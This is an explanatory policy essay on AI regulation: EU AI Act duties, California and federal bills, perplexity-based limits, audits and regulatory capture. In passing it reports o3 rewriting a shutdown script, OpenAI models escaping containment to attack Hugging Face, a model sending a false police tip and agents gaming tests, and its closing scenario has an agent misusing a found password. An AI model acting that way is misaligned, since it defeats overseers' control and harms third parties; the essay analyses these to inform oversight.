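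NHTSA is also rewriting the standards so that makers may no longer need individual exemptions. By July 2026 it had proposed changes to the standards on gear selection, windscreens, tyre labels and brakes, and announced plans to change several more. The brake proposal would remove the pedal requirement for cars that no human can drive but keep the stopping distances. Testers would measure the distance from when the computer sends its braking command, instead of when a foot presses the pedal.

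These changes remove obsolete equipment rules but add no test of whether the car drives well. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* acknowledges that the new brake standard would ensure only that a car can stop when commanded. In July, shortly before winning the exemption, Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles because the software might not detect heavy smoke. None of the eight standards in its application covers that kind of failure.

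NHTSA is working on the first performance standards for automated driving itself, and Morrison expects to have them by the end of the Trump administration. *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, from NHTSA, announces a three-year, $5 million research partnership to help develop the standards.

The new tests will have to be objective, a requirement the crash-test dummy failed to meet in 1972. A fixed set of traffic scenarios would be easy to repeat, but a developer could tune its software to them without making the car safer in other situations. Varying the scenarios would make this harder, but a company whose car failed could argue that its competitors had faced a different test.

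## Design rules for AI systems

Legislators have begun to write design rules for AI, which differ a lot in how much choice they leave the developer. Some require a feature, such as a log or a label. Others ban a function, set a result the system must achieve, or limit how capable a model may become.

| Type of rule | Example | What the developer still decides | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
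| Required feature | EU logging duty for high-risk systems | Almost everything else about the system | Begins December 2027 |
| Required feature | Shutdown capability in California's SB 1047 | How the shutdown works | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Required feature | China's labels on AI-generated content | The model, but little about the label | In force since September 2025 |
| Banned function | EU ban on "nudification" systems | Which safeguards a general image generator uses | In force since December 2, 2026 |
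| Required result | EU accuracy and robustness duty | The method, and to some extent the level | Begins December 2027 |
| Capability limit | OpenAI's perplexity proposal | Everything, up to the limit | Proposal only |

Rules that require a feature or ban a function are design mandates, while rules that require a result are performance standards. A capability limit is like a performance standard, except that it sets a maximum instead of a minimum.

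### The EU's high-risk requirements

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use, not its power. The category covers uses such as hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and border control, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk in itself, but a tool built on it to rank job applicants usually is. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lists the risks that the requirements for high-risk systems address, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and attacks by outsiders.

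Article 12 requires a system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people notice when the system has become risky and monitor how it performs after sale. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the logs must also record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result.

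Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is running. The design has to let them understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. An inspector can easily check that the button exists, but it is much harder to check that the overseer will know when to press it. Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, surveyed 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms in 2022 and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Article 14 addresses part of this problem by also requiring providers to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much.

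Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but doesn't give a number. The provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and protect the system against attacks such as poisoned training data. An accuracy of 90 percent might be fine for sorting job applications by department but unacceptable for detecting tumours, so a single number would make little sense. Without one, however, a provider and an inspector can disagree about what is appropriate.

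### Logging in a credit-scoring tool

A bank's credit-scoring tool is high-risk, so it needs a log, but Article 12 doesn't specify the log's contents for this use. One supplier might record every application, with the time, the model version, the data used, the score, and any change a loan officer made. Another might record only crashes and updates and argue that this is enough.

A technical standard is supposed to settle such questions. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies whose committees include many company engineers, to write standards for the high-risk requirements. Their draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once national standards bodies have approved a text, the Commission decides whether to list it in the EU's Official Journal. A supplier that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity",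 which means authorities assume its product meets the matching legal requirement unless they have evidence that it doesn't. A supplier may ignore the standard, but must then show compliance another way.

The supplier's engineers build the log and describe it in the technical documentation. For credit scoring, the supplier assesses its own work, without an outside inspector. The supplier and the bank must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

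Suppose the supplier updates the model in March, and refusals of applicants over 60 then double. With the fuller log, the bank can trace the change to the update and find the people affected, whereas the thinner log may show only that an update took place. A logging requirement is a design mandate, but its benefit is almost entirely informational. A regulator that demands records after something goes wrong needs somebody to have required them beforehand.

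### Late standards and the new dates

The duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to begin on August 2, 2026. On July 8, 2026, the EU adopted the omnibus, which moved the date to December 2, 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products moved by a year, to August 2, 2028. Parliament approved the omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

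Late standards were a large part of the official reason. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and without their work each supplier would have had to guess what counted as an adequate log or an appropriate level of accuracy. The European Union says in the omnibus that this made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also blames member states, many of which were late in setting up the authorities and assessment procedures that the Act needs. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes access to standards and guidelines as part of the reasoning.

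In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had also applied political pressure by publicly asking for a two-year pause. The missing standards made that request much easier to grant, though they did not cause it.

According to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, an earlier version of the plan would have started the duties only after standards and common specifications became available, with December 2027 as the latest start date for the listed uses. The final law uses fixed dates. This seems the better choice, because under the earlier plan anyone who delayed a standards committee would also have delayed the law. But the standards could still be missing in late 2027, which would leave the EU with the same problem.

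The omnibus also clarifies a grace period. A supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can go on selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch in November 2027 and then avoid major improvements. Most AI products change too often for a supplier to do this for long, but the rule still makes a safety redesign more expensive.

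### SB 1047 and the shutdown requirement

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan, and build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant being able to stop the model's training and shut down every copy or modified version the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and describe in its plan when it would use the capability.

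Supporters of the requirement argued that a developer should not start something it cannot stop. The bill let developers decide how to meet the requirement, and the cost looked modest for a model running in the developer's own data centres. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Opponents worried most about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Early drafts seemed to make the original developer responsible for shutting down copies it could not reach, which would have amounted to a ban on releasing weights. The amended bill covered only copies that the developer controlled. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, still argued that the threat of a "kill switch" would discourage people from building on open models. The amendment resolved the legal part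 of this objection fairly well, but it also exempted the copies that are hardest to stop.

OpenAI, Meta and several members of Congress also opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He said its scope was wrong because it regulated models by size and cost, when a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He thought it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which kept duties to publish safety plans and report incidents but dropped the shutdown requirement.

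Later events suggest that the requirement was feasible. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for every user after the Commerce Department's directive. It is less clear how much the requirement would have helped. A developer has to notice a problem before it can switch a model off, and Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice that one of its models had sent the police a false tip. It also matters whether the model can interfere with the switch. In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes rewrote a script that would have turned it off. Cutting power or network access from outside the model's reach is much more reliable, but the bill would have allowed either method.

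### Companion chatbots and labels

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires a chatbot to disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person might think it is human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default repeat this disclosure at least every three hours and suggest a break. The operator must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images, and must have a published protocol for responding to talk of suicide that includes referring users to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

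The reminder is a design mandate, and an investigator could check compliance by timing it. The protocol is closer to a management-based rule, because the operator writes it. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred operators from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said the bill could lead to a total ban on minors' use of these chatbots. He may have been right, since no developer can promise that a language model will never produce a particular kind of answer.

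There will be little evidence about SB 243's effect for some time. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A rise could mean that more users were in distress, that the software had become better at detecting distress, or that more people were using the product. The reports will not show whether the break reminders shorten conversations.

China's labelling rules, which took effect on September 1, 2025, are much more detailed. Services that generate content must add hidden metadata that identifies the service, and must also add a visible or audible label where the content could mislead people. A mandatory national standard requires the text of an image label to be at least 5 percent as high as the image's shorter side. It allows an audio label to be a rhythm of one short, one long and two short beats, Morse code for "AI". Platforms must check for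 the metadata and tell viewers whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI output.

The Chinese rules rely on metadata and encourage hidden watermarks without requiring them, so they avoid the dispute over whether anyone can watermark text reliably. However, a screenshot removes metadata, and cropping can remove a visible label. The rules forbid malicious removal of labels, but this is unlikely to deter someone planning a fraud. Labels probably work best on people who don't intend to deceive anyone, and good evidence that they change what viewers believe is hard to find.

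The EU has a similar rule. Since December 2, 2026, generative systems that were on the market before August have had to mark their output in a machine-readable format. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The AI Act leaves the choice of technique more open than the Chinese standard does.

### The EU ban on nudification systems

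On the same day, the EU began to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban covers both selling such systems and using them for these purposes.

The rule for providers has two parts. The first bans outright any system intended for making the prohibited material. The second covers general image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it, and their providers break the law only if they lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The omnibus gives examples, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. Under the omnibus, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers may still develop the underlying technical ability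 to generate images.

This drafting should age better than a list of compulsory filters because the duty will change with the state of the art, but it is also less certain. The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft when it began, and are open for comment until January 8, 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The EU had waited for the high-risk standards, but it did not wait for these guidelines. People can recognise a website whose only purpose is to undress people in photographs without a technical standard.

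The early evidence is discouraging. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon of December 2. The tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, seemed to have gone. Lena Schilling, one of the Green members of the European Parliament who commissioned the research, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU.

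One afternoon is too short to judge a law, but the result points to a limit of design rules, which work best on companies with something to lose. The maximum fine of €35 million or 7 percent of turnover should worry a large image-generation company, but an anonymous website may never pay it. The Commission has therefore also sent requests for information to intermediaries, asking Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps out of their stores, search results and social networks.

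### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of rule, which developers would adopt voluntarily for now. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader case for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

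To measure perplexity, a tester gives the model text it has not seen and checks, at each point, how much probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower score means better prediction. If a model gave the right token a probability of one half every time, its log-perplexity would be 0.69, using natural logarithms. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of OpenAI's figures, which convert as follows:

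| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability of the right token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

The measure is attractive because it doesn't saturate the way exams do when models start getting everything right, and because it gives a single number that an auditor could check. METR sees problems with other measures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

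Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures, published Anthropic's own curve, and called perplexity an excellent research tool, but he objected to basing a limit on it. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, when it learns to predict text. It misses much of what makes the model capable because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Kaplan also argued that a limit on perplexity would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

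OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the pretraining score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025, including the invention of reasoning models.

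Comparing companies is difficult too, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, and the negative logarithms add up to 80 for each. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, the first model scores 0.80 and the second scores 0.64, which is past a limit of 0.68. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's would look closer to any limit in a naive comparison. Scoring per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this problem.

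Gaming is harder to fix. A developer under a limit wants its model to look worse at prediction than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but there are probably subtler ones that auditors would need to read the training code and data to find.

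Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development. They answer that a gap in coverage is a reason to add more limits, and that developers could amend the standard as people found ways around it. They worry more about companies stockpiling unused methods, because a company that broke the agreement could then catch up very quickly, so they would also restrict research on pretraining methods. They also note that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge compliance. Their defence is reasonable if the limit is the first of several, but a government that put only this limit into law would mostly be regulating one stage of training.

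Perplexity has already had some success as a disclosure. Within two weeks of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that each would normally keep from competitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three other indicators: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These indicators would not impose limits, but they cover some of what perplexity leaves out.

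### Whether anyone knows what to require

The main criticism of design rules for AI is that nobody yet knows which design makes a model safe. This criticism is strong for rules about how a model learns or reasons. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025, though developers had trained those systems to refuse harmful requests. One current safeguard is to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Pachocki proposes waiting for a successor to this method, and expects the main forms of alignment auditing to become less reliable as models improve. A law that required the current method could leave developers maintaining a monitor that no longer worked.

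Supporters of mandates reply that some safeguards are understood well enough to require. They have a good case for safeguards outside the model. A log records what an agent did whether or not anyone understands why. Protecting model weights from theft, limiting an agent's access to passwords, and keeping a shutdown control out of its reach don't depend on that understanding either, because they use methods from decades of ordinary computer security.

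Known safeguards can still be unreliable, however. OpenAI's models broke out of an environment meant to contain them, then attacked Hugging Face. A mandate to isolate agents would still have been of some use, because it would have given an inspector grounds to examine how well the isolation worked. But the mandate would also have needed to include a test of the isolation.

External safeguards also limit the damage from a bad model without improving the model. They do little when the output itself is the harm, as when a chatbot encourages self-harm in conversation. For such cases, the EU's approach to image generators looks more promising than mandating a fixed design, because it requires safeguards as good as the current best and lets the provider choose which to use.

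Even a well-understood safeguard takes time to specify. Engineers have kept system logs for decades, but the EU asked for a standard on logging in May 2023 and was still postponing the duty to keep logs more than three years later.

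## Laws that join disclosure to a power to change or block a model

Legislators can let a regulator order a safeguard after it has seen evidence of a fault, rather than choosing one in advance. Under this approach, the developer discloses what it knows, someone outside the company checks it, and if they find a problem, the developer must fix the model, delay it or stop using it. Vehicle recalls work roughly this way, and so does the EU's power to make a developer reduce a risk or recall a model.

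A pure reporting law only requires disclosure. SB 53, for example, does not let California's Office of Emergency Services order a developer to change anything. A fixed design rule requires every developer to install the same safeguard, whether or not anyone has found a fault in its models.

A combined law lets the regulator choose the safeguard after making a finding, so it can address hazards that legislators did not foresee. But developers cannot know beforehand what the regulator might order. They also have one more reason to write vague reports, since any report could become grounds for an order against them.

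### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals of this kind. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who does the testing and what happens if the government does nothing.

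| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval required before release | Yes |
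| What the government could block | A model it finds dangerous | Any covered model without approval | A model it finds unacceptably dangerous |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties, seven weeks after publishing a 269-page discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later substantial modification. It placed developers in higher tiers based on how much they and their affiliates had spent on AI development over 36 months, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A spending test can cover a company that has spent billions on training but sold very little, which New York's revenue test would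 miss.

Commerce would have had 180 days from enactment to set up a confidential channel for incident reports. It would also have received the evaluators' reports, which would have been exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, Commerce could then have suspended a model's development or deployment. That power matters more than the fines because a frontier developer would hardly notice the discussion draft's penalty, which was $1 million per violation according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

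Trahan's November revision added a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor without people directing the work. It also made the federal rules a minimum that states can exceed, whereas the July version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws, although a draft under negotiation in the Senate as recently as September would have, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

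The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, turning the summer's de facto licensing into law. FRONTIER lets a company sell a model unless the regulator stops it. An understaffed regulator would therefore let dangerous models through under FRONTIER and delay safe ones under MONITOR.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors published on December 2. It would require developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. This testing requirement might have covered the unreleased models that broke into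 Hugging Face.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could sue without waiting for an official finding from the regulator.

### Who does the testing

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls testing by CAISI and testing by licensed private organisations two of the strongest ways to vet a model before release. CAISI has already run dozens of evaluations, while the private organisations would mostly have to be built from nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discussing an earlier plan for a check before release, suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier labs. This is persuasive for now. Private evaluators might be able to hire and pay specialists more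 easily, but relying on about five customers could make it hard for them to stay independent of the labs.

Either route needs a competent agency. The institute warns that a release check "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a related criticism of the July bill. The bill relied on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license the evaluators and police their conflicts of interest, but it created this office in one line of its definitions section.

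The July bill also gave licensed evaluators broad immunity from lawsuits over harms they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without some immunity, few firms would agree to assess a model that might cause a disaster. But victims could not sue an evaluator for carelessness, so the threat of losing a licence would have to keep evaluators careful.

### When the powers would start

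Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the law was signed. If the president signed it in July 2027, most duties would begin in January 2029. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but would not yet have the evaluators who could determine which models needed to be halted.

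In *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford regard the delay as the draft's biggest problem. They quote the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three on the current path. Even if that figure is too high, the delay is a problem because new models arrive within months. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Sol in September. But a shorter delay would leave less time to recruit evaluators and write standards, and the EU's experience suggests that setting a date doesn't ensure that either will be ready. Starting incident reports and testing at once, and adding binding standards later, would probably be better than delaying everything.

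None of the three is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate filibuster and well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. They will need Republican votes, and Maloy is the only Republican publicly backing any of these proposals in its current form.

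California may act sooner. On November 18 Governor Newsom published a report he had commissioned. It recommends independent monitors in the labs, emergency shutdown orders and state authority to "cap" recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on it from January.

### The White House Accord and the Illinois audits

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which technology leaders signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, has much closer deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

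The auditors should therefore arrive a month before the standards they might audit against. This may be reasonable, since a new auditor needs time to learn how a company works, but an audit that began in January would have to rely largely on the company's own rules. Microsoft, which has agreed to let CAISI test its models, is not one of the six.

The Accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the December deadline would break a promise to the president, but no law sets a penalty for that. The administration has other ways to apply pressure, as Anthropic found in June, and the FTC might treat a false public claim about an audit as deception. Those powers are separate from the Accord, and neither would require the company to fix what an auditor found.

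Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Annual audits suit questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but they are a poor way to judge a particular model, which the developer may have replaced before the auditor finishes.

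| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Next date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Auditors by December 31, 2026; control standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding law, not yet in effect | In effect from the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Proposed bills | Lapse in early January unless Congress passes them |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | None |

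### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their labs. The government could block risky training. A developer whose new model was much stronger than its predecessor would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the new model to help build the next one.

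The wait would cover internal use, which a check on releases does not. Suppose a developer finishes such a model on March 1. With a 90-day wait, the developer could not use it to work on its successor until May 30, and evaluators would have three months to look for sabotage or deception while a mistake could still be contained. The rule would need a way to decide when a model is "much stronger", though, and Anthropic's objections to perplexity show how hard it is to agree on a measure. A developer could also try to avoid the wait by making several smaller improvements, each just below the threshold.

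Amodei's plan goes well beyond the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress a month earlier. That draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result.

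Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The criticism has force because a statute that lists the only permitted grounds for blocking a model can take away powers as well as grant them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. It is unclear how much the backlash influenced the November plan.

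The plan has critics on both sides. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had defended the action against Fable 5, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The MisAnthropic Statement, a November open letter whose signatories include the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Nate Soares, accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Some of Anthropic's staff have asked whether it should stop training stronger models now, even if its competitors carry on. Amodei rejected the idea and opposes a general pause.

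### Disclosing the use of AI to build AI

A government that wants to slow or block automated AI research first has to know how much of it is happening. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to the Senate to ask for mandatory, independent evaluations of "advanced AI models and AI development", and for more examination of models before deployment, both inside and outside the companies (ARI, 2026). Evaluating development would presumably include checking how much a company relies on its models to build new ones. The groups complained that developers had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models.

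The signatories wrote that transparency would "continue to fall short" unless Congress paired it with binding federal standards, and that government, not the companies, should set those standards. The SAFE draft meets that test, unlike the revised FRONTIER Act.

A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how AI systems autonomously research and develop later models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The SAFE draft would go beyond tracking by letting CAISI require a developer to specify limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and then keep to those limits. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

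The monitoring bill would be easier to pass and would do little harm if the fears about self-improvement proved wrong. But if they are right, CAISI might see the figures rise and then have to ask Congress for the power to respond.

### One incident under a combined law

Suppose a combined law requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it. On March 1, a developer testing an agent asks it to repair some software. The agent finds an old password in a log, uses it to get into a supplier's server and reads several files without changing anything. The developer's monitoring system flags the connection on March 8, and the regulator receives the report on March 11.

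This step fails if nobody notices the connection, or if the law defines an incident too narrowly. California's law would probably not require a report because nobody was hurt. The discussion draft that preceded FRONTIER would have worked better here because its definition did not require actual harm, but it left out models that deceive their developers to evade controls, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

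The regulator sends in an outside evaluator, who builds 200 similar tasks, each with a password left where the agent will find it. By April 1 the evaluator finds that the agent uses the password in 18 tasks, or 9 percent. This rate would be too low if the agent recognised some of the tasks as tests and behaved better than usual. It could also be wrong if the developer supplied a different version of the model, which is one reason to put evaluators inside the company.

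On April 12 the regulator orders that all of the agent's outside connections pass through a gateway that rejects any password the agent's operator did not issue. The agent may not connect to outside servers until it passes a retest. The order works like a design mandate for one company, based on a measured fault. But the regulator needs legal grounds for it. Under Anthropic's October draft, a 9 percent rate of password misuse would hardly show an imminent risk of 50 deaths, so the government could not have blocked the model. The developer might also go to court, and if a judge suspended the order, the agent could go back online while the case continued.

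In early May, the evaluator retests the agent on 200 new tasks, and the agent misuses no passwords. This is good news, but if the trials are independent, the agent's true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Over 10,000 such tasks a month, that would allow up to 150 break-ins. The evaluator would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the upper limit to 0.1 percent.

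The retest could also miss a different route, such as the agent persuading an employee to log in for it. By May, the developer may have moved the work to a newer model. If the order named only the old model, the new agent could connect to outside servers without the gateway or a test.

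## How each approach can be captured

People use "regulatory capture" for anything from bribery to a rule they dislike. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule can match a group's preferences without that group having captured anyone. For example, AI developers and the public both want to stop thieves from copying dangerous models. A good case that a firm captured its regulator would also show that the firm influenced the decision and that the public was worse off for it.

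### Four theories

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few firms with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. One benefit firms seek is control over whether new rivals can enter the market. Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, and found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks.

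Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) models an agency that can hide what it learns about a firm from the legislature. The agency sometimes finds proof that the legislature lacks. It can suppress this proof but not forge it, and the firm will reward suppression up to the value of the secret. Suppose a government tester finds a fault that would cost a developer $100 million to fix. The tester's silence is worth up to $100 million to the developer, who could reward it legally, for example with a good job later. If a second tester has an even chance of finding and reporting the same fault, the first tester's silence is worth only $50 million.

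Firms can also overwhelm a regulator with information. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, called this "information capture" in a 2010 article. US agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a firm faces no penalty for sending thousands of technical pages. The volume exhausts the agency's staff and drives away groups that cannot afford experts to read it all.

James Kwak, a legal scholar, described "cultural capture" in a 2014 chapter on the financial crisis. Regulators may adopt an industry's outlook without striking any deal with it, because they identify with its people, admire them or see them every week. This is probably the hardest kind of capture to prove, because a regulator who agrees with the industry may have been persuaded by a good argument.

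*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where innovation is fast, firms know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Frontier AI has all of these features. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, though they have often exploited existing rules. It also expects pressure on a central AI regulator from groups whose work AI threatens, including doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies.

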